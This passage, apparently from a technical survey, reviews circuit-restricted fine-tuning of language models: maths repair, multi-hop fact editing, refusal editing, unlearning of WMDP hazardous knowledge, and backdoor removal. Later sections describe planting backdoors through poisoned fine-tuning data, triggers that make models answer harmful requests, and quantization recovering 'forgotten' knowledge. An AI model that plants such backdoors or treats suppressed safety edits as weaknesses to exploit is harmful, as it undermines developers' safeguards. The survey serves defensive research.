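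For each training problem, they generated one solution by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and another by random sampling. They kept the pairs in which only one solution was right. For example, Gemma 2 9B solved a problem about 67 fourth graders, 38 of them girls, with greedy decoding but got it wrong in a sampled solution.

The two solutions first differ in the punctuation after "38 are girls", but this difference is harmless because the model still reaches the right answer if it continues greedily from there. Prakash and colleagues therefore fed the wrong solution back to the model one token at a time, letting it finish greedily after each one. The model still recovered at every point up to "6 girls were absent, but", and first failed when the next word, "no", was added.

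They call such a word the pivotal token. If *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>, … are the tokens of the wrong solution and *f* is the final answer that the model reaches greedily from a given beginning, then *y<sub>k</sub>* is pivotal when

$$
f(y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}) \text{ is right} \quad\text{and}\quad f(y_1,\dots,y_k) \text{ is wrong}
$$

If the greedy solution is the wrong one, they search the sampled solution for the first token that makes the answer correct. Each problem then becomes a choice between two next tokens, similar to the one between "Mary" and "John". For example, the model should continue "6 girls were absent, but" with "the" rather than "no".

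The next step finds components that favour the desired token. Prakash and colleagues gave every MLP neuron, and the query, key and value part of every attention head, a switch *m* between 0 and 1. The switch changes a component's output *h* to

$$
h' = (1 + m)\,h
$$

so a component with *m* = 1 has twice its normal output. They froze the model and trained the switches to minimise

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\left(\text{logit}_{\text{desired}} - \text{logit}_{\text{undesired}}\right) + \lambda \sum_i m_i
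$$

The second term keeps the number of doubled components small. The method assumes that sound and faulty mechanisms compete inside the model, as Rai and colleagues concluded from their work on parentheses. It selects components that help when strengthened. The task may not depend on these components, and they may not be able to do it alone, so "circuit" has a looser meaning here than in IOI.

Prakash and colleagues used the doubling only to choose components. They then returned all outputs to normal and trained the selected components for 50 steps, using the same logit difference as the objective, and kept the version with the best validation accuracy.

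The table shows accuracy on 2,000 test problems, with the change from the original model in brackets. For the "Any component" column, training used the same pivotal tokens but could change every part of the model. LoRA training used the ordinary training problems instead, and more of them.

| Model | Original | Selected components only | Any component | LoRA | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
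| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 52.5% (+11.4) | 53.2% (+12.1) | 57.9% (+16.8) | 1.59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 88.1% (+7.4) | 87.5% (+6.8) | 85.0% (+4.3) | 0.17% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 79.4% (+5.5) | 80.6% (+6.7) | 74.6% (+0.7) | 0.25% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 78.6% (+4.4) | 78.4% (+4.2) | 79.7% (+5.5) | 0.44% |

The headline gain of 11.4 points comes from Gemma 2 2B, where unrestricted training did slightly better and LoRA did much better. Across the four models, restricting training to the circuit's weights changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.6 points. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so the circuit doesn't explain the improvement.

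The choice of training token made a larger difference. Prakash and colleagues also tried training on the first token where the two solutions differ, such as the punctuation after "girls". Training on pivotal tokens instead, with the same restrictions, gave gains 1.8 to 8.5 points larger. The useful step was locating the pivotal token in the solution, which helped with or without a mask over the model's components.

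The share of components changed also understates the size of the update. The abstract of *Constructive Circuit Amplification* describes 1.59% as the smallest share changed, but it is the largest in the results. Nearly all the components counted are MLP neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 query heads (8 in each of 26 layers), the mask selected about 180 of them on average. Each of these heads has hundreds of thousands of weights, while a neuron has a few thousand. Training therefore changed most of the model's query heads and much more than 1.59% of its weights.

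Restricting the update could still protect other abilities. Training on pivotal tokens did them little harm either way, since neither the restricted nor the unrestricted version lost more than 0.6 points on any of four general measures (two from MMLU and one each from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA). When Prakash and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on first differences instead, its TriviaQA score fell by 4.0 points with unrestricted training and by 0.4 with restricted training. Restricting the update may therefore be most useful when the training examples are poor.

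The LoRA baseline is hard to interpret because it was very sensitive to the learning rate. In OLMo 2 7B, the best rate tried gave 74.6% and the worst gave 44.2%. The test problems come from the same 100 templates as the training problems, with different names and numbers, so the results don't show whether a model that learns to solve new versions of familiar problems also improves on new kinds of problem. Prakash and colleagues didn't train randomly selected components for comparison.

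### Using a multi-hop circuit to write training data

Restricted training might fix a problem with factual edits. A model edited with ROME often repeats the new fact but doesn't use it in multi-hop questions, which require chaining two or more facts. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. The edited model names the new country when asked directly, but still answers "Washington D.C." when asked for the capital of his country of citizenship.

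Yao and colleagues describe the circuit in three steps. Early layers work out the country, called the bridge entity, at the last token of the phrase that describes it. Middle layers carry the bridge entity and the second relation ("capital") to the end of the question. Later layers then look up the answer there. To test this, they replaced the bridge entity at the final token with another. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, replacing France with China should give "renminbi". Such replacements changed the answer as predicted in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing the second relation worked in only about 55% of cases in both models.

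Unedited models also fail on many two-hop questions even though they store both facts, and Yao and colleagues found two kinds of failure. In some cases, the bridge entity never reaches the end of the question or arrives too late. They detected it there in only 17.7% of questions for which Llama 3 8B never used the second fact, compared with 67.8% of those it answered correctly. Copying the entity's representation to the final token usually worked best for these failures. In other cases, the entity was present but apparently too weak to trigger the second lookup, and strengthening its representation worked better.

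This account helps explain why ROME has trouble with questions that chain facts together. Its key comes from the subject's name, but if the edited fact is the second one in the chain, that name doesn't appear in the question. The model has to work out the subject internally and then look up the fact in later layers, which the edit didn't change.

Yao and colleagues used the circuit to write training examples, not to choose which weights to train. In each example, the model must identify an entity from a temporary description and then apply the edited fact to it. One example begins "Japan is colored green", and the model must then name the capital of the country coloured green. The descriptions are arbitrary, which keeps the later test questions out of the training data.

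On MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions about edited facts, this method (CaKE) raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy to 57.3%. LoRA without the extra examples reached 27.6%, and ROME reached 17.6%. In Llama 3 70B, CaKE reached 65.4% and LoRA 53.2%. The extra examples thus added about 30 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one, which suggests that larger models may need less help connecting a new fact with what they already know.

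### Training only the multi-hop circuit

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* introduces MCircKE, a method for choosing which weights to train based on a circuit. For each fact, the researchers build a multi-hop prompt, such as one about who leads Fernando Santos's country of citizenship. They pair it with a corrupted prompt about Lionel Messi, which changes both the country and the answer. They score every connection with EAP-IG and keep the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, 4,000 in GPT-2 Large. They then attach LoRA matrices to the circuit's weight matrices and train the LoRA matrices on the new fact alone.

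An analysis of GPT-2 Large suggests that this would help. Some attention heads mainly affected the bridge entity and others mainly affected the final answer. The median layer was 23 for the first group and 31 for the second, while ROME and MEMIT edit early and middle layers. However, 31 of the 54 heads with a measurable effect contributed substantially to both steps.

MCircKE can also train on CaKE's examples, which allows a rough comparison between choosing the training data and choosing which weights to train. The table shows multi-hop accuracy in percent.

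| Model | Training data | Whole model | Circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | new fact alone | 24.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | with CaKE's examples | 35.0 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | new fact alone | 25.6 | 49.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | with CaKE's examples | 40.5 | 49.4 |

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* tests whether the improvement depends on which weights are free to change, using an ablation on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large. Restricting the weights helped more than adding the examples, and doing both was hardly better than restricting the weights alone. This is the strongest evidence so far that restricted training can improve a result and not just limit its side effects. The last column divides multi-hop accuracy by single-hop accuracy, as a rough guide to how often the model can use a fact it has learned.

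| Parts trained | Single-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 73.17% | 67.73% | 0.93 |
| Full graph | 61.40% | 39.30% | 0.64 |
| MLP blocks only | 58.85% | 26.00% | 0.44 |
| Random edges | 26.35% | 15.13% | 0.57 |

The MLP-only result supports the claim that multi-hop questions need more than a change to stored facts, since the model learned the fact about as well as in full training but used it less often. The random-edge result is less informative because the model trained on random edges failed to learn the new fact three quarters of the time, and in those cases it couldn't use it to answer the multi-hop question. Wang and Veitch's objection to poorly optimised random controls applies here too. The researchers also matched the random set by number of edges, not trainable weights.

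Even the comparison with full training leaves some doubt, because full LoRA training learned the new fact in only 61% of these cases, and 48% with GPT-J. Learning a single statement should be easy with so many adjustable weights, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. The ablation also probably covers only two-hop questions, since its scores for the circuit and the full graph almost exactly match the two-hop results in the main experiment, and MCircKE did much worse on longer chains.

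The lead over CaKE depends on the model and on the length of the chain. These are overall multi-hop accuracies, in percent.

| Model | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE | Lead over CaKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion parameters) | 15.0 | 35.0 | 50.4 | 15.5 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 12.5 | 40.5 | 49.0 | 8.5 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 23.2 | 56.3 | 59.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.0 | 35.4 | 46.2 | 10.8 |

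In GPT-2 Large, the lead is 31 points on two-hop questions, 9 on three-hop questions and only 1 on four-hop questions. It shrinks steadily from GPT-2 Large to GPT-J, as one would expect if larger models need less guidance about where to put a fact. The 10.8-point lead on Qwen, reported in an appendix, breaks this pattern. But CaKE may have been a weak baseline on Qwen, since it did worse than ROME there, while Yao and colleagues found it far better than ROME on Llama 3 8B. The Qwen result therefore doesn't settle whether the advantage lasts at larger sizes.

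MCircKE also uses information that an editor usually lacks. It finds the circuit with prompts that chain together the old facts from the benchmark case, and the test questions cover the same chain after the edit. Circuit discovery doesn't use the new answer, and training doesn't use the multi-hop question. But the circuit already reflects which question will follow, so the method trains the components that connect Fernando Santos to a head of state. Someone who updates his citizenship in a real model can't know whether users will ask about the country's head of state, its capital or its currency. A fairer test would find the circuit with one chain and test the edit on a different one.

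The experiments also don't cover repeated edits. The researchers edited one fact at a time and reran circuit discovery for each. They found that circuits for different facts overlap more than random sets do, so later edits might reuse an earlier circuit. But many edits would then change the same components, and the paper doesn't test whether they would interfere with each other.

### Training the components that cause mistakes

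Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, look for components that cause wrong answers, unlike the methods above, which target components that support the right ones. They define an error circuit as a sparse set of units whose suppression corrects a model's mistakes without changing its correct answers. This reverses the usual test, in which ablating a circuit should make performance worse.

Liu and colleagues use units smaller than MLP neurons. The MLP blocks in recent models have three weight matrices, and they treat each row of each matrix as a separate unit. They leave attention heads alone. They first collect problems that the model gets wrong, then have another language model correct each solution with as few changes as possible. In one example, a shopper gets 20% off a $100 string trimmer and a $200 leaf blower, then buys ear muffs for $50. In the original solution, the model took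 $20 off each tool and got a total of $310. The correction changes the leaf blower's discount to $40 and the total to $290, and keeps the rest of the reasoning.

Finding the error circuit takes three stages, all with the model's weights frozen.

1. **Supervised search.** Gradient descent trains a switch on every row. The objective rewards switching rows off if this makes the corrected solutions more probable and keeps the model's existing correct solutions probable. A budget limits how many rows can be off.
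2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model, with those rows off, writes four solutions to each problem. A solution's reward depends on its final answer and on a score for its reasoning from another model. Training then adjusts the switches to favour the better solutions.
3. **Pruning.** The method switches rows back on in groups whenever accuracy stays within a set tolerance.

The second stage is there because the first only measures how probable the model finds a solution written by something else. When the model writes freely, an early mistake can lead it somewhere that no reference solution covers. The update depends on how much better a solution is than the others for the same problem:

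$$
A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \bar r_i}{\max(s_i, \epsilon)}
$$

Here *r<sub>i,k</sub>* is the reward for solution *k* to problem *i*, *r̄<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>i</sub>* are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

An operator could simply delete the rows. On a mixed set of problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, deletion raised accuracy from 0% to 50.5% in Qwen3 8B and from 6.0% to 69.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and colleagues instead restored the rows and trained only those rows on the corrected solutions. This raised accuracy on the same set slightly further, to 53.5% in Qwen and 75.5% in Llama. Each circuit contained about 1.5% of the eligible rows.

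The next table gives results on public benchmarks after training. "Other benchmarks" is an average over eight tests of general abilities, and "first stage only" means training the rows found by the supervised search.

| Model | Test | Original | LoRA | First stage only | RESCUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 80% | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | Other benchmarks | 66.6% | 66.8% | 65.0% | 66.6% |
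| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 73% | 50% | 73% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Other benchmarks | 62.4% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 61.3% |

On Qwen3, ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA gains 8 points and RESCUE gains 11, so most of the gain doesn't require a circuit. The 3-point difference was measured with only one random seed. On Llama, LoRA lowered GSM8K accuracy by 23 points, which reflects how it was trained more than the value of circuits. Comparing RESCUE with its first stage alone is more useful, because both versions use the same corrected solutions and training procedure but train different rows. The later stages added 4 points in both models, which suggests that the choice of rows matters. But pruning can also change the number of rows, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of which rows are trained from the effect of how many.

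A second experiment raises more doubt about the maths circuit. Liu and colleagues repeated the method on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Training Qwen3 on corrected medical answers, using a circuit found from medical errors, raised its GSM8K accuracy from 80% to 86%. LoRA on the same data raised it to 85%. More than half of RESCUE's improvement in maths therefore appears even without training on maths problems or using a maths circuit. Both datasets contain short, explicit reasoning followed by a clearly marked answer, and learning to write this way may account for much of the gain.

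On medicine itself, the models mostly learned the answers to particular questions, and the repair hardly carried over to new ones. Accuracy on the set of failed questions rose from 3% to 78.5% in Qwen3 and from 0% to 81% in Llama, but these figures include the questions used for training. Accuracy on the public benchmark rose from 59% to 60% in Qwen3 and stayed at 59% in Llama. If the method had corrected new errors at the same rate as the collected ones, both benchmark scores would have risen to around 90%.

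GSM8K results differ between the two models. After repair, Qwen3 solved 53.5% of the problems it had previously failed and made about 55% fewer errors on the public benchmark, so the correction carried over well. Llama solved 75.5% of the problems it had previously failed but made only about 15% fewer errors on the benchmark.

Liu and colleagues also studied five narrower kinds of error for each model, such as confusing a unit price with a total cost, and built 100 similar problems for each kind. Switching off the circuit for one kind of error raised accuracy on its problems to between 76% and 95%. As a control, they started the search from ten random sets of rows for each of four error types. The resulting circuits averaged at most 13.5% accuracy, and the best reached 30%, while RESCUE reached at least 90% on the same problems. This is good evidence that the selected rows take part in these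 errors. But the control tested only switching rows off, not training them, so it doesn't show that the error circuit is the best place for a weight edit.

They then reworded the problems without changing the numbers or the steps, and switched off the original circuits again. Accuracy rose in all ten cases, by 46 points on average in Llama but only 15 in Qwen3. On one set, switching off the circuit had raised Qwen3's accuracy from 2% to 93% with the original wording, but raised it only from 28% to 42% with the new wording. A new circuit found from the reworded problems brought accuracy to 95%. So in Qwen3, much of what the search finds seems to depend on a problem's wording and not only on the faulty step. Rewording alone also fixed some of the original failures, since accuracy on this set rose from 2% to 28% before any intervention.

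When the researchers repaired the five errors in turn, each time starting from the previously repaired model, the earlier repairs largely held, and none lost more than 8 points. Qwen3's scores on other tests barely changed, but Llama's accuracy on MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems, fell from 48% to 42%. A developer who plans many small repairs would therefore need to test the model with all the repairs combined, as well as testing each repair.

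### Training random heads instead

The most direct comparison between a circuit and a random set comes from work on languages with little training data. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) took models that could judge the sentiment of Indonesian text and trained them to do the same in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau, with only 25 to 100 examples per language. They found a circuit for Indonesian sentiment with a version of CD-T, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts. They then trained only the circuit's attention heads and the model's normalisation layers.

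In Llama 3.2 1B, the circuit had about 63 of the model's 512 heads. For comparison, Nur'aini and colleagues also trained as many heads drawn at random from outside the circuit, trained the whole model, and used LoRA. The table's "New languages" column gives average accuracy in the four target languages. The last two columns show what the model retained, first on Indonesian sentiment and then on sorting texts by topic.

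| Model | Parts trained | New languages | Indonesian sentiment | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 49.8% | 73.5% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Circuit heads | 54.4% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Random other heads | 53.6% | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | LoRA | 50.3% | 73.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Whole model | 55.3% | 62.4% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 30.1% | 56.0% | 20.0% |
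| Llama 3.2 3B | Circuit heads | 58.7% | 77.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random other heads | 58.7% | 77.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LoRA | 55.1% | 73.1% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Whole model | 60.1% | 71.5% | 5.0% |

Training the whole model gave slightly better results in the new languages but nearly destroyed its ability to sort texts by topic. Training only a few heads avoided this, whether or not they belonged to the circuit, so the benefit comes mainly from training so few heads. The circuit's heads had a small advantage on a fourth test, recognising emotions in Indonesian, by 4 points in the smaller model and 3 in the larger one.

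Random heads did this well even though the circuit was important to the original task. Mean-ablating the circuit in the 3B model reduced accuracy on Indonesian by 54%, while ablating the random heads reduced it by 4%. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that training can either edit the existing mechanism or get other heads to do similar work. Hase and colleagues found that a layer's importance in tracing was a poor predictor of how well a factual edit there would work, and this result extends their finding to training.

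Heads that CD-T scored close to zero were worse substitutes for the circuit. In the 1B model, training them reached only 50.5% in the new languages, and topic accuracy was 10.6 points lower than with the circuit. A circuit may therefore help an editor avoid a poor choice of heads, even if it isn't the only good choice. The comparison with LoRA and full training is also limited, because Nur'aini and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method and didn't tune those two separately.

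They point out that their random control depends on having found the circuit first, because it excludes the circuit's heads. Someone who hasn't found the circuit would have to draw from all the heads. About 12% of the 1B model's heads are in the circuit, so a random draw of 63 would include around eight of them, which seems unlikely to make the result much worse. For a developer who mainly wants to keep other abilities intact, freezing most of the model may matter more than knowing exactly which part to train.

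## Building a restriction or removal into the weights

A partial repair can still be useful, as when training halves a model's errors on school maths. A restriction has to meet a stricter standard, because people may search for inputs on which it fails, and one such input can be enough to defeat it. Developers can test only a sample of inputs, but the restriction has to hold on all of them. If they publish the weights, it also has to survive any changes other people later make to the model.

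A change in the weights can stop a behaviour by suppression or removal. Suppression keeps the behaviour out of the model's output but leaves the underlying knowledge or mechanism in place, while removal destroys that knowledge or mechanism. Ordinary tests of the model's answers can't show which has happened. Training a model to refuse is suppression by design, since the knowledge stays in the model. Unlearning and backdoor removal are supposed to achieve removal.

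### Adding refusal through a circuit

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) edited models to refuse one category of harmful request. They wanted to avoid having to steer a model every time it runs. Their method, C-ΔΘ, has two stages.

The first stage finds a circuit for refusal. It runs the model twice on each harmful prompt, once with the opening words of a refusal added and once with the opening words of a compliant answer. EAP-IG then scores how much each output channel of each MLP block contributes to the difference in the model's next-token predictions. The first stage averages the absolute scores over all prompts and keeps the top 15% or 20% of channels. Each channel corresponds to a fixed slice of the block's output matrix, so the circuit determines which weights to train, typically less than 5% of the model's parameters.

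The second stage fine-tunes two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, with all weights outside the circuit frozen. One copy learns to refuse (θ<sup>+</sup>) and the other learns to comply (θ<sup>−</sup>). The difference between them, multiplied by a strength α, is added to the original weights θ<sub>0</sub>:

$$
\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})
$$

Kasliwal and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 3, looking for the one that gave the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless prompts under 10% for most categories and under 15% for health and legal advice. The result is an ordinary checkpoint that runs at the same speed as the original.

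As they describe the calculations, both first-stage runs and both second-stage copies use only harmful prompts, so nothing in the training teaches the model to keep answering harmless ones. The selectivity must therefore come mostly from distinctions the model already makes and from the choice of α.

Kasliwal and colleagues tested six Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on five categories of harmful prompts: crime, hate, sexual content, unqualified health advice and unqualified legal advice. After editing, the models refused between 14.2% and 92.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 1.0% to 64.6% before. They also refused between 0.6% and 15.8% of harmless prompts, up from at most 1.4%. Results were best for crime, hate and sexual content, and worst for health and legal advice, where the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests is less clear.

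Activation steering, which adds a refusal direction to the residual stream at run time, was much less selective than C-ΔΘ. On crime prompts, both methods made Gemma 3 4B refuse about 90% of harmful requests, but steering also made it refuse 68.0% of harmless ones, compared with 2.8% for C-ΔΘ. A conditional version, which steers only when a classifier flags the prompt, did about as well as C-ΔΘ on crime in Llama 3.1 8B, but it made Llama 3.2 1B refuse nearly half of the harmless prompts.

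General abilities mostly survived in the two models Kasliwal and colleagues studied most closely, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original and school maths scores within 2.5. Instruction following fell more, from 73.9% to 65.4% in Llama after the edit for sexual content. On a separate set of prompts written to get around safeguards, Llama's refusal rate rose from 32.0% to between 53.4% and 92.4%, depending on the edit. Kasliwal and colleagues left for later the harder test of using prompts designed against the edited models.

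### How much the circuit contributes to refusal

Two controls test whether the choice of channels matters. One trains the same MLP output matrices without restricting the update to a circuit. The other uses the lowest-scoring channels instead of the highest-scoring ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model refused, with the percentage of harmless prompts it refused in brackets.

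| Model | Category | Original | No circuit | Lowest-scoring channels | C-ΔΘ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Crime | 42.2 (1.2) | 86.0 (15.4) | 65.0 (1.2) | 83.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hate | 61.8 (1.4) | 79.6 (0.8) | 74.6 (1.0) | 83.6 (1.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Health | 12.2 (1.2) | 49.2 (13.8) | 19.0 (0.8) | 51.4 (10.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Legal | 4.4 (1.2) | 46.8 (7.6) | 18.8 (1.6) | 42.6 (6.2) |
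| Llama 3.1 8B | Sexual | 8.4 (1.2) | 63.6 (3.8) | 46.2 (1.8) | 63.8 (7.2) |
| Gemma 3 4B | Crime | 34.8 (0.4) | 83.0 (3.0) | 79.8 (2.8) | 90.8 (2.8) |
| Gemma 3 4B | Hate | 64.6 (0.4) | 85.0 (1.0) | 87.0 (0.6) | 91.0 (1.2) |
| Gemma 3 4B | Health | 4.6 (0.4) | 52.4 (12.4) | 62.6 (26.4) | 52.2 (9.6) |
| Gemma 3 4B | Legal | 1.0 (0.4) | 34.0 (6.4) | 27.2 (8.2) | 36.8 (11.2) |
| Gemma 3 4B | Sexual | 8.0 (0.4) | 75.0 (3.4) | 70.6 (3.2) | 74.2 (3.2) |

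Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the method's selectivity to the circuit. Their main example is crime in Llama, where using the circuit cut refusals of harmless prompts from 15.4% to 2.6%. Averaged over Llama's five categories, the edited model refuses 65.0% of harmful prompts with or without the circuit, and it refuses 5.6% of harmless prompts with the circuit and 8.3% without it. Most of that gap comes from crime, and excluding it leaves a difference of 0.2 points. In Gemma, using the circuit raises refusals of harmful prompts by about 3 points and leaves refusals of harmless prompts almost unchanged.

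The lowest-scoring channels did about 20 points worse on average in Llama, but only about 4 points worse in Gemma. They also caused fewer refusals of harmless requests in Llama, which suggests that the edit was simply weaker. Kasliwal and colleagues used the α chosen for the circuit on both sets of channels. A larger α for the lowest-scoring channels might have narrowed the gap, so Wang and Veitch's objection to poorly optimised controls applies here too.

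C-ΔΘ also fails to confine an edit to its intended category. In Llama, the circuits for any two categories share nearly three quarters of their channels. On another benchmark, the edit for crime raised refusals of harmful health prompts from 50% to 90%, while the edit for health raised them only to 80%. That benchmark has about ten prompts per category, so the difference between the two edits means little, but the spread to other categories is clear. This spread helps a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests in general, but it is a problem for one who wants to forbid legal advice and still allow health advice.

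All these results come from a single random seed. Seth and colleagues, three of whom also worked on C-ΔΘ, point out that the study reports only one discovered circuit, so it can't show how much the outcome varies between discovery runs.

### Separating what to forget from what to keep

Unlearning usually starts with two datasets, a forget set of questions the model should no longer be able to answer and a retain set of tasks it should still do. The two can conflict because the same component may matter to both. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for these conflicts by using a learned mask to find a separate circuit for each dataset.

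The method then treats each circuit as a logical formula. A component that works only when two inputs are both active is an AND gate, and disabling either input stops it. A component that needs only one of the two is an OR gate, and both inputs have to be disabled to stop it. A solver looks for an assignment that turns the forget circuit off and leaves the retain circuit on.

Suppose the retain circuit needs both *B* and *D*. If the forget circuit needs both *A* and *B*, disabling *A* breaks it without affecting the retain circuit. If the forget circuit needs only one of *A* or *B*, both must be disabled to break it, which conflicts with the retain circuit's need for *B*. Chen and colleagues train components like *A* only to forget, and conflicting components like *B* both to forget and to retain at once.

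They tested this on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out biological or cyber attacks, and on prompts that elicit toxic answers. The table shows results for Zephyr 7B on the cyber questions, with sentiment classification as the retained task. WAGLE is an earlier method that scores individual weights. "Other tasks" is the average over seven unrelated benchmarks.

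| Method | Parameters changed | Cyber questions wrong | Retained task right | Other tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 44.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
| Same loss, all weights | 100% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 38.4% |
| CLUE | 58% | 73.3% | 91.0% | 38.8% |

CLUE came close to the 75% error rate expected from guessing, and its 91% score on the retained task beat the other methods. But the original model scored well below 91% on that task, so part of the result is new learning from the retain set. Performance on the other tasks collapsed so far that a developer could hardly use the model. Most of those tasks offer two or four options, so guessing would score roughly a third.

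An edit that changes 58% of the parameters is also neither small nor targeted. Chen and colleagues found that larger circuits led to better forgetting, which would be expected if sparse circuits leave out some of the paths that produce the behaviour.

### Removing backdoors

A backdoor makes a model behave in a way its developer didn't intend whenever an input contains a certain trigger. Someone can plant one by adding a few poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. Backdoors are a good test for circuit methods because researchers who plant one know exactly which behaviour should disappear.

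In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of backdoor in two 8-billion-parameter models. One made the model refuse harmless requests, one made it answer harmful ones, and one made it misclassify texts written as poetry. They then trained two masks together, one to find a clean model that ignores the trigger and the other to find a small circuit that reproduces the backdoor. The table shows how often the backdoor worked before and after they deleted the neurons left out of the clean model.

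| Model | Backdoor | Neurons deleted | Original task | New dataset | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4% → 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Misclassification | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% | 69.7% → 66.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 75.5% → 75.7% |
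| Qwen3 8B | Harmful answers | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 76.1% → 74.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Misclassification | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% | 77.2% → 76.3% |

Deleting very few neurons mostly disabled each backdoor, with little loss in MMLU score. The headline result, a drop from 100% to 0.4% in how often the trigger worked, is the best of the six results on new data. The poetry trigger, which is a style rather than a fixed string, still worked 30.1% of the time in Llama.

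The deletion may also have disabled the refusal backdoor without removing it. In Llama, a circuit of about 1.7% of the neurons could reproduce this backdoor on its own, and the circuit's overlap with the clean model was also 1.7%. If Yu and colleagues calculated both figures the same way, nearly the whole circuit remained after the deletion.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, make the fine-tuning itself easier to inspect. Ordinary LoRA adds a low-rank matrix whose internal dimensions have no fixed meaning. Their version, TopKLoRA, adds the following to a layer's output for an input **x**, up to a constant:

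$$
B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(A\mathbf{x})\big)
$$

The matrix *A* produces a set of values called latents. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero, and *B* turns the remaining latents into a change in the output. Each latent therefore works like a steering vector with its own condition for switching on.

Masiak and colleagues used this to fine-tune three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned ones. They ranked latents by how much each accounted for the difference between a prompt with the trigger and the same prompt without it. They accepted a circuit only if, on new prompts, ablating it stopped the backdoor every time and keeping it while ablating the rest of the adapter preserved the backdoor.

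Ablating the accepted circuits removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of held-out triggered prompts. After ablation, models whose adapters covered several layers followed instructions about as well as a model that had never been poisoned. Circuits in ordinary LoRA adapters were up to ten times larger, covered half or more of the adapter, and were no more specific than random sets of the same size. A developer can make the ablation permanent by zeroing the matching columns of *B*.

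This is the cleanest removal among these studies, but it works only if the developer used TopKLoRA from the start. The frozen base model never contained the backdoor, so the method only has to clean the adapter. Masiak and colleagues note that earlier attempts to remove backdoors from ordinary fine-tuned models by ablating attention heads gave inconsistent results.

Both methods also need examples with the trigger, which a developer who only suspects a backdoor won't have. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) needs them too, although it uses no circuit. It represents a backdoor as a single direction and edits that direction out of each layer in turn. The direction overlaps with the directions involved in refusal, so deleting it entirely made models less safe. The edit has to preserve the overlapping part.

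### Testing whether forgetting survives quantization

Quantization stores each weight as one of a small number of values, 16 in the common 4-bit formats. This adds no information to the model, so if it answers a forgotten question correctly after quantization, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Recovery after quantization is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

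Small edits are especially vulnerable to quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.12 rounds to 0.1, and it still rounds to 0.1 after an edit raises it to 0.13. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that several unlearning methods changed the average weight by 47 to 828 times less than the smallest gap between 4-bit values. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which quantization disturbs every weight by a limited amount and the effect depends on the shape of the loss around the unlearned model.

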